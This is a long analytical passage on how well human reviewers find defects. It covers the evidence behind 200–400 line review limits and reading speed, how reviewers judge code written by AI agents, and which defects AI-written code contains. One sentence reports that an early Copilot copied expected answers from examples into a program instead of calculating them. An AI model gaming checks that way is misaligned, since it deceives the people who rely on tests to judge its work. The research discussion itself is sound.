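One attentive reviewer has roughly an even chance of finding an ordinary fault in a few hundred lines of code. In two quite different experiments, the detection rate was 54 percent for people reading whole programs against a specification and 52 percent for people reviewing a change on a screen. Experienced professionals with a specification may reach 60 percent. For security faults that reviewers have no special reason to look for, the measured rates are 3, 21, 21 and 65 percent, the last for a fault well known enough to appear in textbooks.

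No single percentage can summarize all of this, because the detection rate depends on which defects the code contains. Take the rates from the vacation experiment, 52 percent for the ordinary bug and 21 percent for the missing check, and suppose that they hold for all defects of those two kinds:

```
80 ordinary bugs, 20 missing checks:  0.52 × 80 + 0.21 × 20 ≈ 46 found
20 ordinary bugs, 80 missing checks:  0.52 × 20 + 0.21 × 80 ≈ 27 found
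```

The same people, reading with the same care, would find 46 percent of the defects in one case and 27 percent in the other.

The rates also come from people who worked alone on short programs or changes and knew they were in a study. A second reviewer would find some of the defects the first one missed, but reviewers would probably find a smaller share of defects in longer changes or when they are busy.

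None of the code came from an agent, either. An agent that rarely gets a calculation wrong but often omits input checks would lower a team's detection rate even if reviewers read as carefully as before.

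## Choosing how much code to review at once

Guides to code review commonly recommend reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time, reading fewer than about 500 lines an hour, and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes. These limits come from a 2006 study at Cisco. Changes now exceed the first limit more often. *We 3.5x'd Our Pull Requests with AI* reports that in one team that adopted AI tools, the average pull request grew from 232 to 817 lines and the median from 66 to 210. The article cites the Cisco study to support its inference that the team's reviews have become less thorough.

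### The Cisco study

Smart Bear, which sold a review tool called Code Collaborator, ran the study with the Cisco developers who made MeetingPlace, a teleconferencing product. The company published a summary, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*, in AgileConnection. For ten months, 50 developers on three continents reviewed every change before it went into the shared code, completing 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. Code Collaborator displayed the old and new versions side by side and recorded the number of lines, the hours spent and the defects logged. Smart Bear's founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that this was production code and not an academic exercise.

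The defect log wasn't fully reliable, so the researchers picked 300 reviews at random and counted defects by reading the discussions. They counted any change the review prompted as a defect. Conley reports that reviewers found an average of 32 defects per thousand lines. They found none in 61 percent of the reviews, and in the rest the density ranged from 10 to 130.

The density of defects found was highest in reviews of fewer than 200 lines, often several times the average, and fell steeply in longer reviews. No review of more than 250 lines had a density above 37. Smart Bear concluded that 200 lines was a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum. Density was also above average for reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines an hour, while 87 percent of reviews faster than 450 lines an hour had below-average density.

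Smart Bear's article derives the time limit from the other two. If nobody should review more than 400 lines, or read faster than 400 lines an hour, then nobody should review for more than an hour. The article adds that people generally do worse at demanding tasks after 60 to 90 minutes, but it doesn't compare the defects that Cisco's reviewers found in their first hour with those they found later.

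### Why density can't show what reviewers missed

Suppose a 100-line change has five defects and a 1,000-line change has ten, and reviewers find three in the first and six in the second:

| | 100-line change | 1,000-line change |
|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 5 | 10 |
| Defects found | 3 | 6 |
| Found-defect density (per thousand lines) | 30 | 6 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% |

Reviewers found four-fifths fewer defects per line in the longer change, although they were equally good at finding defects in both changes. The longer change had fewer defects per line to find, perhaps because much of it was renamed variables or repetitive test data.

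AgileConnection's article justifies defect density as a measure of effectiveness by reasoning that if two people review the same code, the one who finds more defects was more effective, and that dividing by the number of lines makes reviews of different code comparable. The first step is sound because both reviewers face the same defects. The second works only if every change has about the same number of defects per line, but the article says to expect at least 50 per thousand lines in new code and perhaps 20 to 30 in mature code.

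Chance also produces more extreme densities in short changes. A reviewer who finds one defect in a 10-line change has a density of 100 per 1,000 lines, and one who finds none has a density of zero, with nothing possible in between. In a 1,000-line change, the easy and difficult stretches partly average out. Even if size had no effect on reviewers, the highest densities would mostly come from short changes. This makes the difference between short and long changes look larger on a chart, but it doesn't explain a fall in the average.

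Some of the study's findings are hard to reconcile. Conley describes no clear relationship between the size of a change and how fast people read it, except among a few novices. The researchers also concluded that reviewers found defects at a constant rate per hour, whatever the size of the review. But density depends only on those two quantities:

```
found-defect density = 1,000 × (defects found per hour) / (lines read per hour)
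```

If neither depended on size, density couldn't depend on it either. Conley also noticed this inconsistency. The likely explanation is that "constant" was too strong a word. The evidence for it was that 94 percent of reviews found fewer than 20 defects an hour, but the rate could still vary a lot below that limit. A blog post, *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020), reports that in the same study, defects found per hour began to fall above 300 lines and fell significantly above 500.

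The size limit is also uncertain. In a white paper, Smart Bear puts the steep fall in defect density at 300 lines instead of 200. The programmer David MacIver (2016) found it unclear whether the 200 lines are lines added or the length of the whole diff, and guessed the former. A change that rewrites 150 lines removes 150 and adds 150, so it is under the 200-line limit if only added lines count, but over it if the whole diff counts.

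Smart Bear's white paper, which presents a "70-90% yield" as what a team "should get", is also a source of the often-repeated claim that reviews within these limits find 70 to 90 percent of defects. The Cisco study can't have measured this, because its researchers counted only the defects reviewers found. They didn't seed defects or trace later bugs back to the reviews. In the experiments described earlier, attentive reviewers found about half of the ordinary faults.

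None of this proves the limits wrong. Reviewers may well miss more in long changes, but the Cisco figures can't show whether they do.

### Reading speed and detection rate

Paulk and Kemerer studied review speed using measured detection rates. *An Empirical Study of Process Discipline and Software Quality* (Paulk, 2005) used data from a course called the Personal Software Process, in which professional programmers write ten programs and keep detailed records of their work. From the seventh program on, they review their own code before compiling it. Compiling translates a program into a form the computer can run and exposes many typing mistakes. Because compiling and testing can reveal defects that the programmer missed in review, Paulk could calculate the share of all eventually known defects that review had found.

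Programmers who read 200 lines an hour or fewer found 52 to 55 percent of the defects in their code, depending on the language and on how Paulk treated outliers. Those who read faster found 42 to 44 percent. The comparison covered 613 reviews of C programs and 330 of C++ programs, and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance in either group.

Paulk also estimated the effect of speed while holding program size, coding time and the programmer's ability constant. Each extra hour spent per thousand lines was associated with a detection rate 2 to 4 percentage points higher. Slowing from 400 to 200 lines an hour means spending five hours per thousand lines instead of two and a half, which on this estimate adds 5 to 10 points. The plots showed no speed at which reviews became much better. The four factors together explained only about a tenth of the variation in detection rates, and many programmers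 found either all of their defects or none.

In *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, Kemerer and Paulk (2009) analyzed 371 and 246 programs from the same course, accounting for differences between individual developers. Slower reading still went with a higher detection rate. At 200 lines an hour or fewer, programmers found more than half of the defects in their code and nearly two-thirds of those in their designs.

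These measurements are better than Cisco's, but they cover a different activity, programmers checking their own work. The programmers already knew what each line was for and were unlikely to notice if they had misunderstood the task. Many of the defects would never reach a reviewer today, because the code has to compile before anyone opens a pull request.

The programmers also chose their own speed. Someone who finds a defect may stop to record and fix it, and these delays could explain part of the association between slower reading and finding more defects. The same is true of the Cisco reviews, where people had to type a comment about each problem they found. Only an experiment that assigned reading speeds at random could rule this out.

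Paulk found no benefit from slower reading in another set of records, from a team that maintained a high-reliability system. In 162 formal inspections, inspectors found 72 percent of the defects when they read faster than 250 lines an hour and 61 percent when they read at or below that speed, a difference that could easily be chance. Paulk suggests that the team's many other quality controls made up for hurried inspections. But any missed defects that later controls caught would have lowered the inspections' detection rate. The inspectors may instead have slowed down for code they expected to be difficult.

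NASA's records have a similar limitation. Shull and Seaman compared inspections whose pace, in pages per hour, was within NASA's recommended range with those outside it:

| | Recommended pace | Other inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Average defects found | 13.8 | 6.5 |
| Average defects found per page | 1.84 | 0.30 |
| Average person-hours per inspection | 15.3 | 5.4 |
| Average defects found per person-hour | 1.08 | 1.75 |

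Teams that kept to the recommended pace found about twice as many defects but used nearly three times as many hours. The gain in defects found came from inspections held before 1995. From 1995 onward, the two groups averaged 4.4 and 4.1 defects, which is no real difference, although only 23 of these newer inspections followed the recommendation. The inspections covered requirements, designs and test plans as well as code. The data don't include a count of missed defects, so they show the extra time slower inspection takes more clearly than how much it improves detection.

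Shull and Seaman also tested NASA's advice to keep inspection meetings under two hours. Teams found an average of 23.6 defects in the 36 inspections that ran longer, compared with 7.1 in the other 644. The longer meetings probably covered more material, and some may have been several meetings recorded as one. Teams found fewer defects per person-hour in the longer meetings (0.8 compared with 1.7), which could be because they were tired or because they had more members. The data provide no evidence that inspectors stop finding defects after two hours.

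### Does a longer change hide more defects?

To isolate the effect of size, an experimenter could plant the same five defects in a 150-line change and in a copy padded with 600 harmless lines, then give the two versions to different reviewers. If reviewers of the padded copy found fewer defects, the extra lines would be the cause.

The closest evidence is a 2019 study by Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli, which found, according to *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, that people reviewed small changes significantly better than longer and more complex ones. This supports the advice to keep changes small, but the finding combines length and complexity, which don't always go together. An online textbook chapter called *Modern Code Review* (not the Google study of that name) contrasts a 400-line change that merely declares a well-documented interface with a 50-line change to an intricate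 parallel algorithm, which takes far more effort to review.

The same chapter gives what looks like strong evidence for the 400-line limit. According to the chapter, Mariotto and colleagues found that "66% to 75% of all defects" in 212,687 pull requests from 82 open-source projects were detected in changes of 200 to 400 lines.

The number of pull requests is right, but the abstract of *From Assessment to Enhancement of Pull Requests at Scale* describes different research. Mariotto, Medeiros Adriano and colleagues (2025) used a language model to score the quality of those pull requests on six software-engineering competencies. They also compared how six models rewrote pull-request descriptions and asked 38 professionals to judge the results. The abstract doesn't mention defects found in review or any limit on size.

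Even if the figure were genuine, it wouldn't be a detection rate. It would be the share of all found defects that were in mid-sized changes, which depends on how many defects those changes contained in the first place. Suppose a project's changes contain 1,000 defects, of which 800 are in mid-sized changes:

```
mid-sized changes:  800 defects present, 320 found  (detection rate 40%)
all other changes:  200 defects present, 140 found  (detection rate 70%)

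mid-sized share of found defects = 320 / (320 + 140) ≈ 70%
```

Mid-sized changes account for 70 percent of the defects found, even though reviewers do much worse on them than on the others.

Reviewers' decisions give a rough indication that scrutiny doesn't increase in proportion to the length of a change. Graphite, which sells review software, reports in *change requests by pr size* that reviewers requested changes on 2 percent of pull requests under 50 lines and 9.4 percent of those with 1,001 to 2,000 lines. If every 50 lines had the same independent 2 percent chance of prompting a request, a 1,500-line change would prompt one 45 percent of the time (1 − 0.98³⁰). The reported rate was about a fifth of that. Like the Cisco data, these figures could mean that reviewers examine long changes less closely or that long changes contain more routine code.

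Larger pull requests aren't steadily more likely to be involved in later bugs either. In *Does Order Matter?* (2026), the share involved in later bugs was above 60 percent for pull requests with two or three files, 35 percent for those with ten, and above 59 percent for those with 20 or more. The overall correlation between the number of files and involvement in later bugs was 0.017, or practically zero. A later bug occurs only when someone makes a mistake and the reviewer misses it, so reviewers could still be catching a smaller share of the defects in long changes if those changes had fewer defects per line. But a team can't assume that a pull request is safe because it has only a few files.

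### Why long changes might be harder to review

According to *Modern Code Review*, a reviewer has to keep the existing system, the proposed change and the ideal solution in mind at once. In a review of Smart Bear's book on the Cisco study, the engineer Jack Ganssle says that readers kept going back to the lines where variables were defined, and takes this as a sign of limited short-term memory. In a longer change, the definition is less likely to still be on the screen, so the reader more often has to scroll back to it or rely on memory.

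Reviewers also read long changes differently from short ones. According to the textbook chapter, they mostly read changes of under 175 lines from the first file to the last. With longer changes, some start by skimming the easy parts, while others find the central edit and work outward. When a change is very large, they may go through it one commit at a time or read only the tests first. These approaches are sensible, but reviewers may only glance at the less central files.

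Smart Bear's article assumes that density falls because reviewers skim long changes rather than spend weeks on them. The Cisco data don't support that explanation very well, because most reviewers didn't read long changes any faster. Eye-tracking experiments provide some evidence that a hasty start slows the detection of defects. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* describes an experiment by Uwano in which people who spent too little time on a first scan of the code took longer to find its defects. Sharif, Falcone and Maletic replicated the experiment in 2012 and found that a longer first scan led to quicker detection.

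Tiredness surely affects long review sessions, but the evidence doesn't show when it sets in. *Modern Code Review* says that defect discovery falls to almost nothing after about an hour. That would be hard to reconcile with NASA's long meetings unless the inspectors found nearly everything in the first hour. A reviewer may find less in the second hour because of tiredness or because the obvious defects are gone. To tell which, researchers would need to know when each reviewer found each defect and how many remained.

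The number of possible links between files grows faster than the number of files. Three files make three pairs, ten make 45, and 20 make 190. The files in most pairs are unrelated, but the reviewer doesn't know in advance which pairs matter. This explanation fits the Microsoft finding that comments became noticeably less useful in reviews of 20 or more files.

Smaller changes don't remove such links. The sales chart's later fault came from two short pull requests, each of which looked fine on its own. If both edits had been in one longer change, the reviewer would at least have seen them side by side. A line limit makes each piece easier to read, but it can also put related pieces in different reviews.

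### What the limits cost and which to keep

Reading time is the number of lines divided by the review rate. For a 1,200-line change:

```
at 400 lines an hour:  1,200 / 400 = 3 hours, or three one-hour sittings
at 200 lines an hour:  1,200 / 200 = 6 hours, or six one-hour sittings
```

Czerwonka and colleagues reported that Microsoft developers spend an average of six hours a week reviewing code, which is enough for two such changes at the faster speed or one at the slower. At 400 lines an hour, the team whose average pull request grew from 232 to 817 lines now needs about two hours to read one, up from about 35 minutes.

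Splitting the 1,200 lines into six pull requests of 200 lines leaves the same amount to read, and it may not get the code merged sooner. *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?* (2022) found that smaller pull requests were accepted and merged no sooner than larger ones.

If the 1,200-line change contains 20 defects, Paulk's estimate implies that reading it at 200 lines an hour instead of 400 would take three more hours and find roughly one or two more of them. That is probably worth the time for code that handles payroll, but not for an internal chart. The estimate comes from people reviewing their own programs, so a team would do better to measure the gain by seeding defects in its own changes.

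The limit on speed has the best support of the three, but 500 lines an hour is too generous. The course data support a limit of 200 or fewer, which is closer to the 125 to 150 that Fagan planned for. No study has found a speed at which detection drops sharply, so 200 is a reasonable target rather than a strict cutoff. A team can calculate its review speed from the times in its review tool. Someone who approves an 800-line change after ten minutes, for example, has gone through it at 4,800 lines an hour. Smart Bear thought that anyone going faster than 1,000 was probably not looking at the code.

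The time limit is based mostly on general knowledge about concentration. Taking a break after an hour or so does little harm if the reviewer comes back to finish. But a reviewer may treat the limit as a deadline and approve whatever code is left, which lets more defects through than reviewing it while tired would.

The advice to keep changes small is plausible, and the 2019 study supports it, but nobody has shown that detection drops at 200 lines or at 400. A team can still use a limit for planning. At 200 lines an hour, a 90-minute sitting covers 300 lines, so a 400-line change needs a second sitting. The limit should count lines that need thought, not generated files or mechanical renames. Changes under the limit still need careful review. Smart Bear recommended at least five minutes even for a one-line change, and the missing "+ 1" in the sales chart was a defect in a single line.

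## Judging code that an agent wrote

If an agent and a colleague submit identical diffs for the averaging function, both missing the same "+ 1", any difference in how often reviewers catch the defect must come from what they believe about the author. Agents may also write different code from people, with different defects, so researchers can isolate the effect of reviewers' beliefs by putting different author labels on the same code.

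### The same code under different labels

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 385 participants. Each reviewed a change that included a proposed revision, a small rewrite offered in response to a reviewer's comment, and decided whether to accept the revision. GitHub and similar platforms let people accept these revisions with a single action. The researchers suspected that people would rely on them more when the code was hard to follow. They compared simple with complex code, revisions labelled as human with those labelled as AI, and correct with incorrect revisions.

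In the experiment, "over-compliance" meant accepting an incorrect revision and "under-compliance" meant rejecting a correct one. Over-compliance was significantly more common when the code was complex. The label people saw had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no firm evidence that complexity mattered more under one label than the other.

A small label effect could still exist. If half of the participants saw an incorrect revision, and half of those saw each label, then about 96 people judged an incorrect revision under each label. The margin of error for the difference between two groups of that size is as much as 14 percentage points:

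```
margin = 1.96 × √( 0.5 × 0.5 / 96 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 96 ) ≈ 0.14
```

An experiment of this size could therefore miss a difference of five or ten points. The participants also had an easier task than most reviewers, because the revision showed them which lines to judge. But the result for complexity applies no matter who wrote the code. If an agent solves a task with more complex code than a colleague would have written, reviewers will probably accept more of its mistakes, even if they don't care who the author is.

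*Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking* (Huang, Leach and colleagues, 2020) reported a bias against machines, though its figures show very little of one. The researchers had 37 students in a brain scanner judge 60 pull requests, which changed fewer than three lines on average, with 25 seconds for each. They used a photograph or a computer avatar to present each author as a man, a woman or an automated repair tool, and swapped these labels between two groups of students so that each pull request appeared under more than one.

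The students accepted 78.0 percent of the pull requests with the machine label, 79.7 percent of those with a man's photograph and 84.4 percent of those with a woman's. The overall variation was statistically significant but small, and most of it came from the higher rate for women. With about 574 decisions per label, the 1.7-point gap between machines and men could easily be chance. The experiment predates coding agents and measured how often students accepted a patch, not whether they noticed defects. In the same year, Bertram, Hong and colleagues (2020) used eye tracking in *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* and found that people reviewed patches differently depending on where they thought the patches came from. Yet their participants were more comfortable giving a critical task to an automated repair tool.

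One experiment found that people fixed more bugs when they knew that a machine had written the code. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects containing faulty code from an early version of Copilot. The researchers told half of them where the code came from. Those people fixed 57.7 percent of the bugs on average, compared with 44.6 percent for the others, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.042). They did better on eight of the 12 bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. They also searched more and reported a heavier mental workload. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realized a language model wrote the code.

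This was a debugging task rather than a review. All participants knew they were supposed to check and repair the code, and they could run it, edit it and ask Copilot for help. A reviewer reading a diff may do none of these things. Still, participants found more problems when they had a reason to be suspicious, much as reviewers do when told to look for security problems.

That reason may no longer apply now that developers expect AI-written code everywhere. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (2026) describes an experiment in which each participant reviewed four pieces of code. Participants were told whether the author had used AI and whether the author was a junior ("Level 1") or a "Principal" engineer. The author's seniority biased their ratings, but the disclosure of AI use didn't. Three of the four pieces contained two or four seeded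 bugs, but the research questions were about ratings, not the share of bugs found.

These experiments give little reason to expect that labeling code "AI-generated" will help reviewers catch more defects. The one clear benefit was among 28 people debugging code from an old model.

### What reviewers say they do

Reviewers report a large difference in how they judge AI-authored and human-authored pull requests. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, 78 percent of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-authored pull requests. Respondents answered matching questions about pull requests written by people and those generated mainly by AI. About 65 percent reported less initial trust in the AI-authored ones, 24 percent reported the same level and 11 percent reported more. When asked directly, 61 percent said they required more evidence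 before approving an AI-authored pull request.

| Respondents' answers | Human-authored | AI-authored |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high initial trust | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Low or very low initial trust | 6.7% | 40.2% |
| Usually approve once tests cover the risky behavior | 41.0% | 23.8% |
| Usually approve once they can reason through all critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| If they can't verify one part in time, approve and note the uncertainty | 19.8% | 5.5% |
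| If they can't verify one part in time, ask for specific evidence | 44.7% | 28.7% |
| If they can't verify one part in time, block the change | 19.4% | 43.9% |

The respondents also checked difficult logic differently when the author was an AI. For human-authored changes, 53 percent said they sometimes trusted the author's reasoning, while only 15 percent said they trusted AI output because it passed the tests. More of them ran or inspected tests for AI-authored changes (65 percent, compared with 52 for human-authored ones), and more rewrote part of the logic themselves (21 percent, compared with 11). They reported using about the same number of methods overall, an average of 2.9 for AI-authored changes and 3.0 for human-authored ones.

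None of this shows that they catch more defects. The question about blocking was about a part of the change that the reviewer already knew they couldn't verify. A policy of blocking doubtful changes doesn't help when the reviewer doesn't notice a problem, such as the missing check in the vacation experiment.

Stricter standards can also stop good changes. Rahman and colleagues warn that requiring extra checks on every AI-authored change, regardless of the evidence that came with it, could waste reviewers' time.

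People's accounts of their own reviewing are also unreliable. The students in Huang's study acknowledged a bias against machines but not a gender bias, although their decisions differed more between men and women than between men and machines. Most of the developers whom Braz and Bacchelli surveyed said they always considered security, but only after the survey had mentioned it. Rahman's questionnaire asked matching questions about human and AI authors, including one about what makes AI-authored changes harder to approve. The researchers acknowledge that this wording may have influenced the answers and that what people report can differ from what they do.

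Rahman and colleagues cite an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful, that the code had more problems, or that each problem took more attempts to fix.

### Approving code without understanding it

Diomidis Spinellis, a software engineering researcher, thinks that reviewers of AI-written code are at a severe disadvantage. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), he starts with a programmer changing unfamiliar code without AI. The programmer must first understand the code, because a change made without understanding it will probably fail. Writing the change therefore checks the programmer's understanding. When an agent writes the change and it passes the automated tests, the reviewer doesn't have that check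 and has to judge for themselves whether they understand the change.

Spinellis argues that people are bad at judging whether they understand code, and that AI makes this worse in two ways. Language models write code that looks correct even when it's faulty, and people tend to trust automated systems and check their output less. A reviewer can therefore approve a change they wrongly believe they understand.

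The check that Spinellis describes was never very strict. Programmers introduced at least 19 of the 34 faults in Basili and Selby's programs while writing them, so writing code doesn't guarantee understanding it well enough to get it right. The check also applied to authors, not reviewers. A reviewer could always approve a colleague's change without understanding it, but the colleague had at least been forced to think about it. If an agent writes a change and the reviewer misunderstands it, the change may enter the shared code without any person having understood it.

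Reviewers seem to worry about who owns and understands AI-authored code. Rahman and colleagues asked what would make people stop a review until they had more information. For human-authored changes, 15 percent included unclear ownership in their answers, compared with 29 percent for AI-authored ones. Of the respondents who explained why they found AI-authored changes harder to approve, 30 percent mentioned unclear intent or doubts about whether any person understood the code. A participant in Tang's experiment similarly said that a human coder can explain their ideas but Copilot's reasons are unknown.

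A reviewer can test their understanding objectively by writing down what a function should return for an unusual input and then running it. If they expect the sales chart to produce 24 averages from thirty days and it produces 23, either they have misread the code or the code is wrong. But a reviewer has to choose to run this kind of test, whereas a programmer can't avoid it when writing a change.

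There is good evidence that people overestimate their understanding. Spinellis cites research on the "illusion of explanatory depth", in which students thought they understood devices such as sewing machines and can openers much better than they did, but he says only that this could well apply to code. Basili and Selby's experiment provides more direct evidence, because the professionals in it were overconfident, although participants judged their own results more accurately after reading code than after testing it.

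Spinellis also infers that junior programmers are more likely to accept faulty AI-written code, because people with little skill tend to overestimate their ability. Experience made little or no difference in the vacation experiment or in Basili and Selby's experiment, but neither used AI-written code or tested whether beginners were more overconfident.

Of Tang's 28 participants, 11 praised the style and readability of Copilot's code, but they also found some of its mistakes ridiculous. In a program for managing a zoo, Copilot had given a lion feathers, and in another program it had copied the expected answers from the examples into the code instead of calculating them. Those faults were easier to recognize than many human ones. Current agents make fewer blunders of this kind, so a larger share of their remaining mistakes may well look reasonable. Mahmud's finding that AI reviewers miss a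 language model's own bugs more often than mechanical ones fits this idea, but it doesn't show that human reviewers do the same. To test that, researchers would have to put the same defect into unlabeled code in an agent's usual style and in a colleague's, and compare how often reviewers detect it.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that people trust automated systems too much, known as automation bias. Spinellis cites studies from other fields in which people accepted incorrect recommendations and overlooked problems that the automation had missed. But Singh's participants were not measurably more willing to accept an incorrect revision when it had an AI label, and Rahman's respondents said they trusted AI less than people. The bias may still affect programmers who use an AI while writing code. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Perry and colleagues, from before 2025, in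 which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but felt more confident about its security. Reviewers may also trust the passing tests rather than the agent, and comparing author labels wouldn't reveal that.

Spinellis is right that a reviewer can approve a change while misunderstanding it, but the evidence doesn't show that this happens more often with an agent's code than with a colleague's. The clear difference is that nobody has had to understand the agent's code before it reaches the reviewer.

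### The defects in AI-written code

Reviewers catch some kinds of defects more often than others, so their detection rate could change if an agent makes different mistakes than humans do. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) compared more than 500,000 samples of Python and Java. The human code came from over 17,000 GitHub projects. Pre-2025 versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder wrote the rest, working from the short descriptions that programmers had attached to the original functions. The researchers looked for defects with static analysis tools, which check code against a list of rules without running it.

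The models' code was shorter, simpler and more repetitive. It had more errors in assigning values to variables, more unused code and more leftover debugging code. The human code had more complicated control flow, more flawed algorithms and more mishandled errors. In Python, the models produced about 4,000 fewer defective samples than people did, but in Java they produced 22,000 more. In both languages, the models produced more samples with security vulnerabilities, including passwords or other secrets written directly into the code and "command injection", which lets an attacker make the program run their commands.

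These results are a poor guide to what an agent's pull request contains today. Nobody compiled or ran the models' code, whereas a coding agent runs its code and fixes much of what fails. One of the listed errors, using a variable before giving it a value, often crashes a program at once, so an agent would usually find it before review. The human code came from established projects and may already have been tested and repaired, so the comparison is partly between first drafts and finished work. Static analysis tools also can't determine what a function is meant to do. They would not flag a sales chart that omits the latest week, but some of the rules flag code merely for having too many branches, which is a maintainability problem.

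Gao, Tahir and colleagues (2025) reviewed 126 studies in *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* and have since extended their search to June 2026. The studies most often reported functional and stability bugs, and attributed many of them to hallucination, where a model invents something, such as a library that doesn't exist. These counts reflect what researchers chose to study as well as what models get wrong, and they mix several generations of models because the search goes back to 2020.

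The review also describes a survey of 34 practitioners and researchers that is more useful for predicting what reviewers will miss. Respondents found most bugs in AI-written code easy to identify, and syntax errors the simplest to fix. They had trouble diagnosing misunderstandings of the task, unconfirmed assumptions and forgotten edge cases, which also most resemble human mistakes. Agents can remove many of the easy bugs by compiling and testing their work. If the hard ones remain, the defects that reach a reviewer will increasingly resemble the missing check in the vacation experiment, which most reviewers overlooked, rather than the SQL injection, which most found.

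Practitioners' complaints about agents' pull requests fit this expectation. Among Rahman's respondents who found AI-authored changes harder to approve, 41 percent said that the AI lacked context about the project, such as its business rules, undocumented constraints and earlier decisions. The resulting defects may not be visible in the diff. Another 29 percent mentioned code that looks right but is wrong, and 27 percent mentioned the size and number of the changes.

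More recent data from one company suggests that AI-authored changes don't need unusually many repairs after merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) compared AI-labelled pull requests with others by the same author in the same month, controlling for size. Authors were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase within seven days of an AI-labelled pull request. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which defects shouldn't cause, so they were busier in general. The researchers estimated the difference between the two effects at 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.78).

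The measure is coarse, as the researchers say. Authors opened a bug fix within a week of about 45 percent of all pull requests, and the study couldn't tell whether the fix had anything to do with the earlier change. The longest period it covered was 14 days, and it left out repairs by anyone else. Even an accurate count of repairs wouldn't give the detection rate:

```
colleagues' changes:  20 defects, 10 caught, 10 escape  (detection rate 50%)
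agents' changes:      12 defects,  2 caught, 10 escape  (detection rate 17%)
```

Both sets of changes need ten repairs, although reviewers do three times as well on the first set. The study didn't classify the defects, so it doesn't show whether current agents forget edge cases or misunderstand a project more often than people do.

### When defects become rare

If agents keep improving, reviewers will read more and more changes that have no defects, which could make them worse at noticing the defects that remain. Psychologists have found that in visual search tasks, such as looking for weapons in X-ray images of luggage, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare.

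Part of the explanation may be that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Another part is that the same clue means less when defects are rare. Suppose a certain oddity is ten times as common in defective changes as in correct ones. The odds that a change with this oddity is defective are ten times the odds for changes in general:

```
50 of 100 changes defective:  (50 / 50) × 10 = 10    → 91% chance of a defect
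 2 of 100 changes defective:  ( 2 / 98) × 10 ≈ 0.2   → 17% chance of a defect
```

A reviewer who asks about the oddity in the first case may reasonably let it pass in the second. They would avoid many false alarms but miss more of the few defects there are.

The experiments on reviewers don't show whether this happens in code review, because none of them compared people who saw defects often with those who rarely did. Basili and Selby's programs all contained at least six faults, and every copy of the vacation change contained two. Singh's participants each judged only one revision, so they couldn't get used to seeing good or bad ones. The effect may be weaker in code than in X-rays, because reviewers usually find maintainability problems even in code that works, which could keep them reading closely.

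A direct test would have two groups of reviewers, with each reviewer checking 40 changes. In one group, 20 of the changes would contain a defect, and in the other only two would. Both groups would get the same two defective changes near the end, and the experimenters would compare how often each group caught them. At 15 minutes per change, each reviewer would need ten hours. If the true detection rates were 50 and 35 percent, the test would need roughly 80 reviewers per group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

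A more reliable agent would still be worth using even if it made reviewers much less attentive. Suppose an agent's defects fall from 20 per 100 changes to five, and reviewers catch only 20 percent of them instead of 50. Four defects would then escape instead of ten. If reviewers catch half of the defects to begin with, reducing the number of defects by more than half would let fewer escape even if reviewers stopped catching any.

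The effect would cause more trouble for a team that measures its detection rate by seeding defects. If 100 changes a week contain two real defects, planting four more triples the number that reviewers encounter. This may make reviewers more alert than usual, in which case the measured rate would be too high. Planting one a week would affect their alertness less, but the team would need almost two years to plant 100.

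## Preparing and reading a change so that more is found

A team has little control over how rare defects are, but it can change what reviewers see and how they read it. Of the practices researchers have tested, telling reviewers to look for security faults has had the largest measured effect. Splitting a change into smaller ones is more popular advice, but reviewers did not find more defects in the main experiment on it.

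### Splitting a change by purpose

A "tangled" change does several unrelated things at once. For example, an agent asked to smooth the sales chart might also tidy up the code that sends email. To untangle the change, the author groups the edits by purpose and opens a separate pull request for each group, making sure each request compiles and passes its tests on its own.

In *The effects of change decomposition on code review*, Marco di Biase and colleagues tested untangling with 28 participants, 12 of them professional developers and 16 graduate students. Each participant first added three features to a small Java game to learn the code, then reviewed a change of about 100 lines in seven files, which contained three seeded defects. The change added code for the behavior of one of the game's enemies and moved a method from all the enemy classes into a shared parent class. Half of the participants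 received the change as one pull request and half as two.

Each group had 14 people and 42 chances to find a defect. The people with one pull request found 20 (48 percent) and those with two found 17 (40 percent), a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.6). The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect in either direction. Even if all 42 chances were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about 21 percentage points, so splitting the change might have lowered the share of defects found by 28 points or raised it by 14.

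The result for false alarms was clearer. The group with one pull request raised six and the group with two raised one (p = 0.03), for false-alarm rates of 23 and 6 percent. One reviewer of the tangled version complained that only one class used a certain method, when related classes used it too.

Splitting the change into two pull requests did not significantly change reviewing time. The median review took about 14 minutes with one pull request and 13 with two. Reviewers with two pull requests took longer to find a second defect after the first, perhaps because they had to switch between pages, but this difference could also be due to chance.

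On this evidence, reviewers make fewer mistaken comments on untangled changes and take no longer to review them. Untangling might help more with a tangled change of 800 lines, where reviewers would have more to sort out. It can do harm when the parts only look unrelated, like the two edits that together broke the sales chart. If one edit relies on something that another alters, the author should keep them together.

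### Choosing which file comes first

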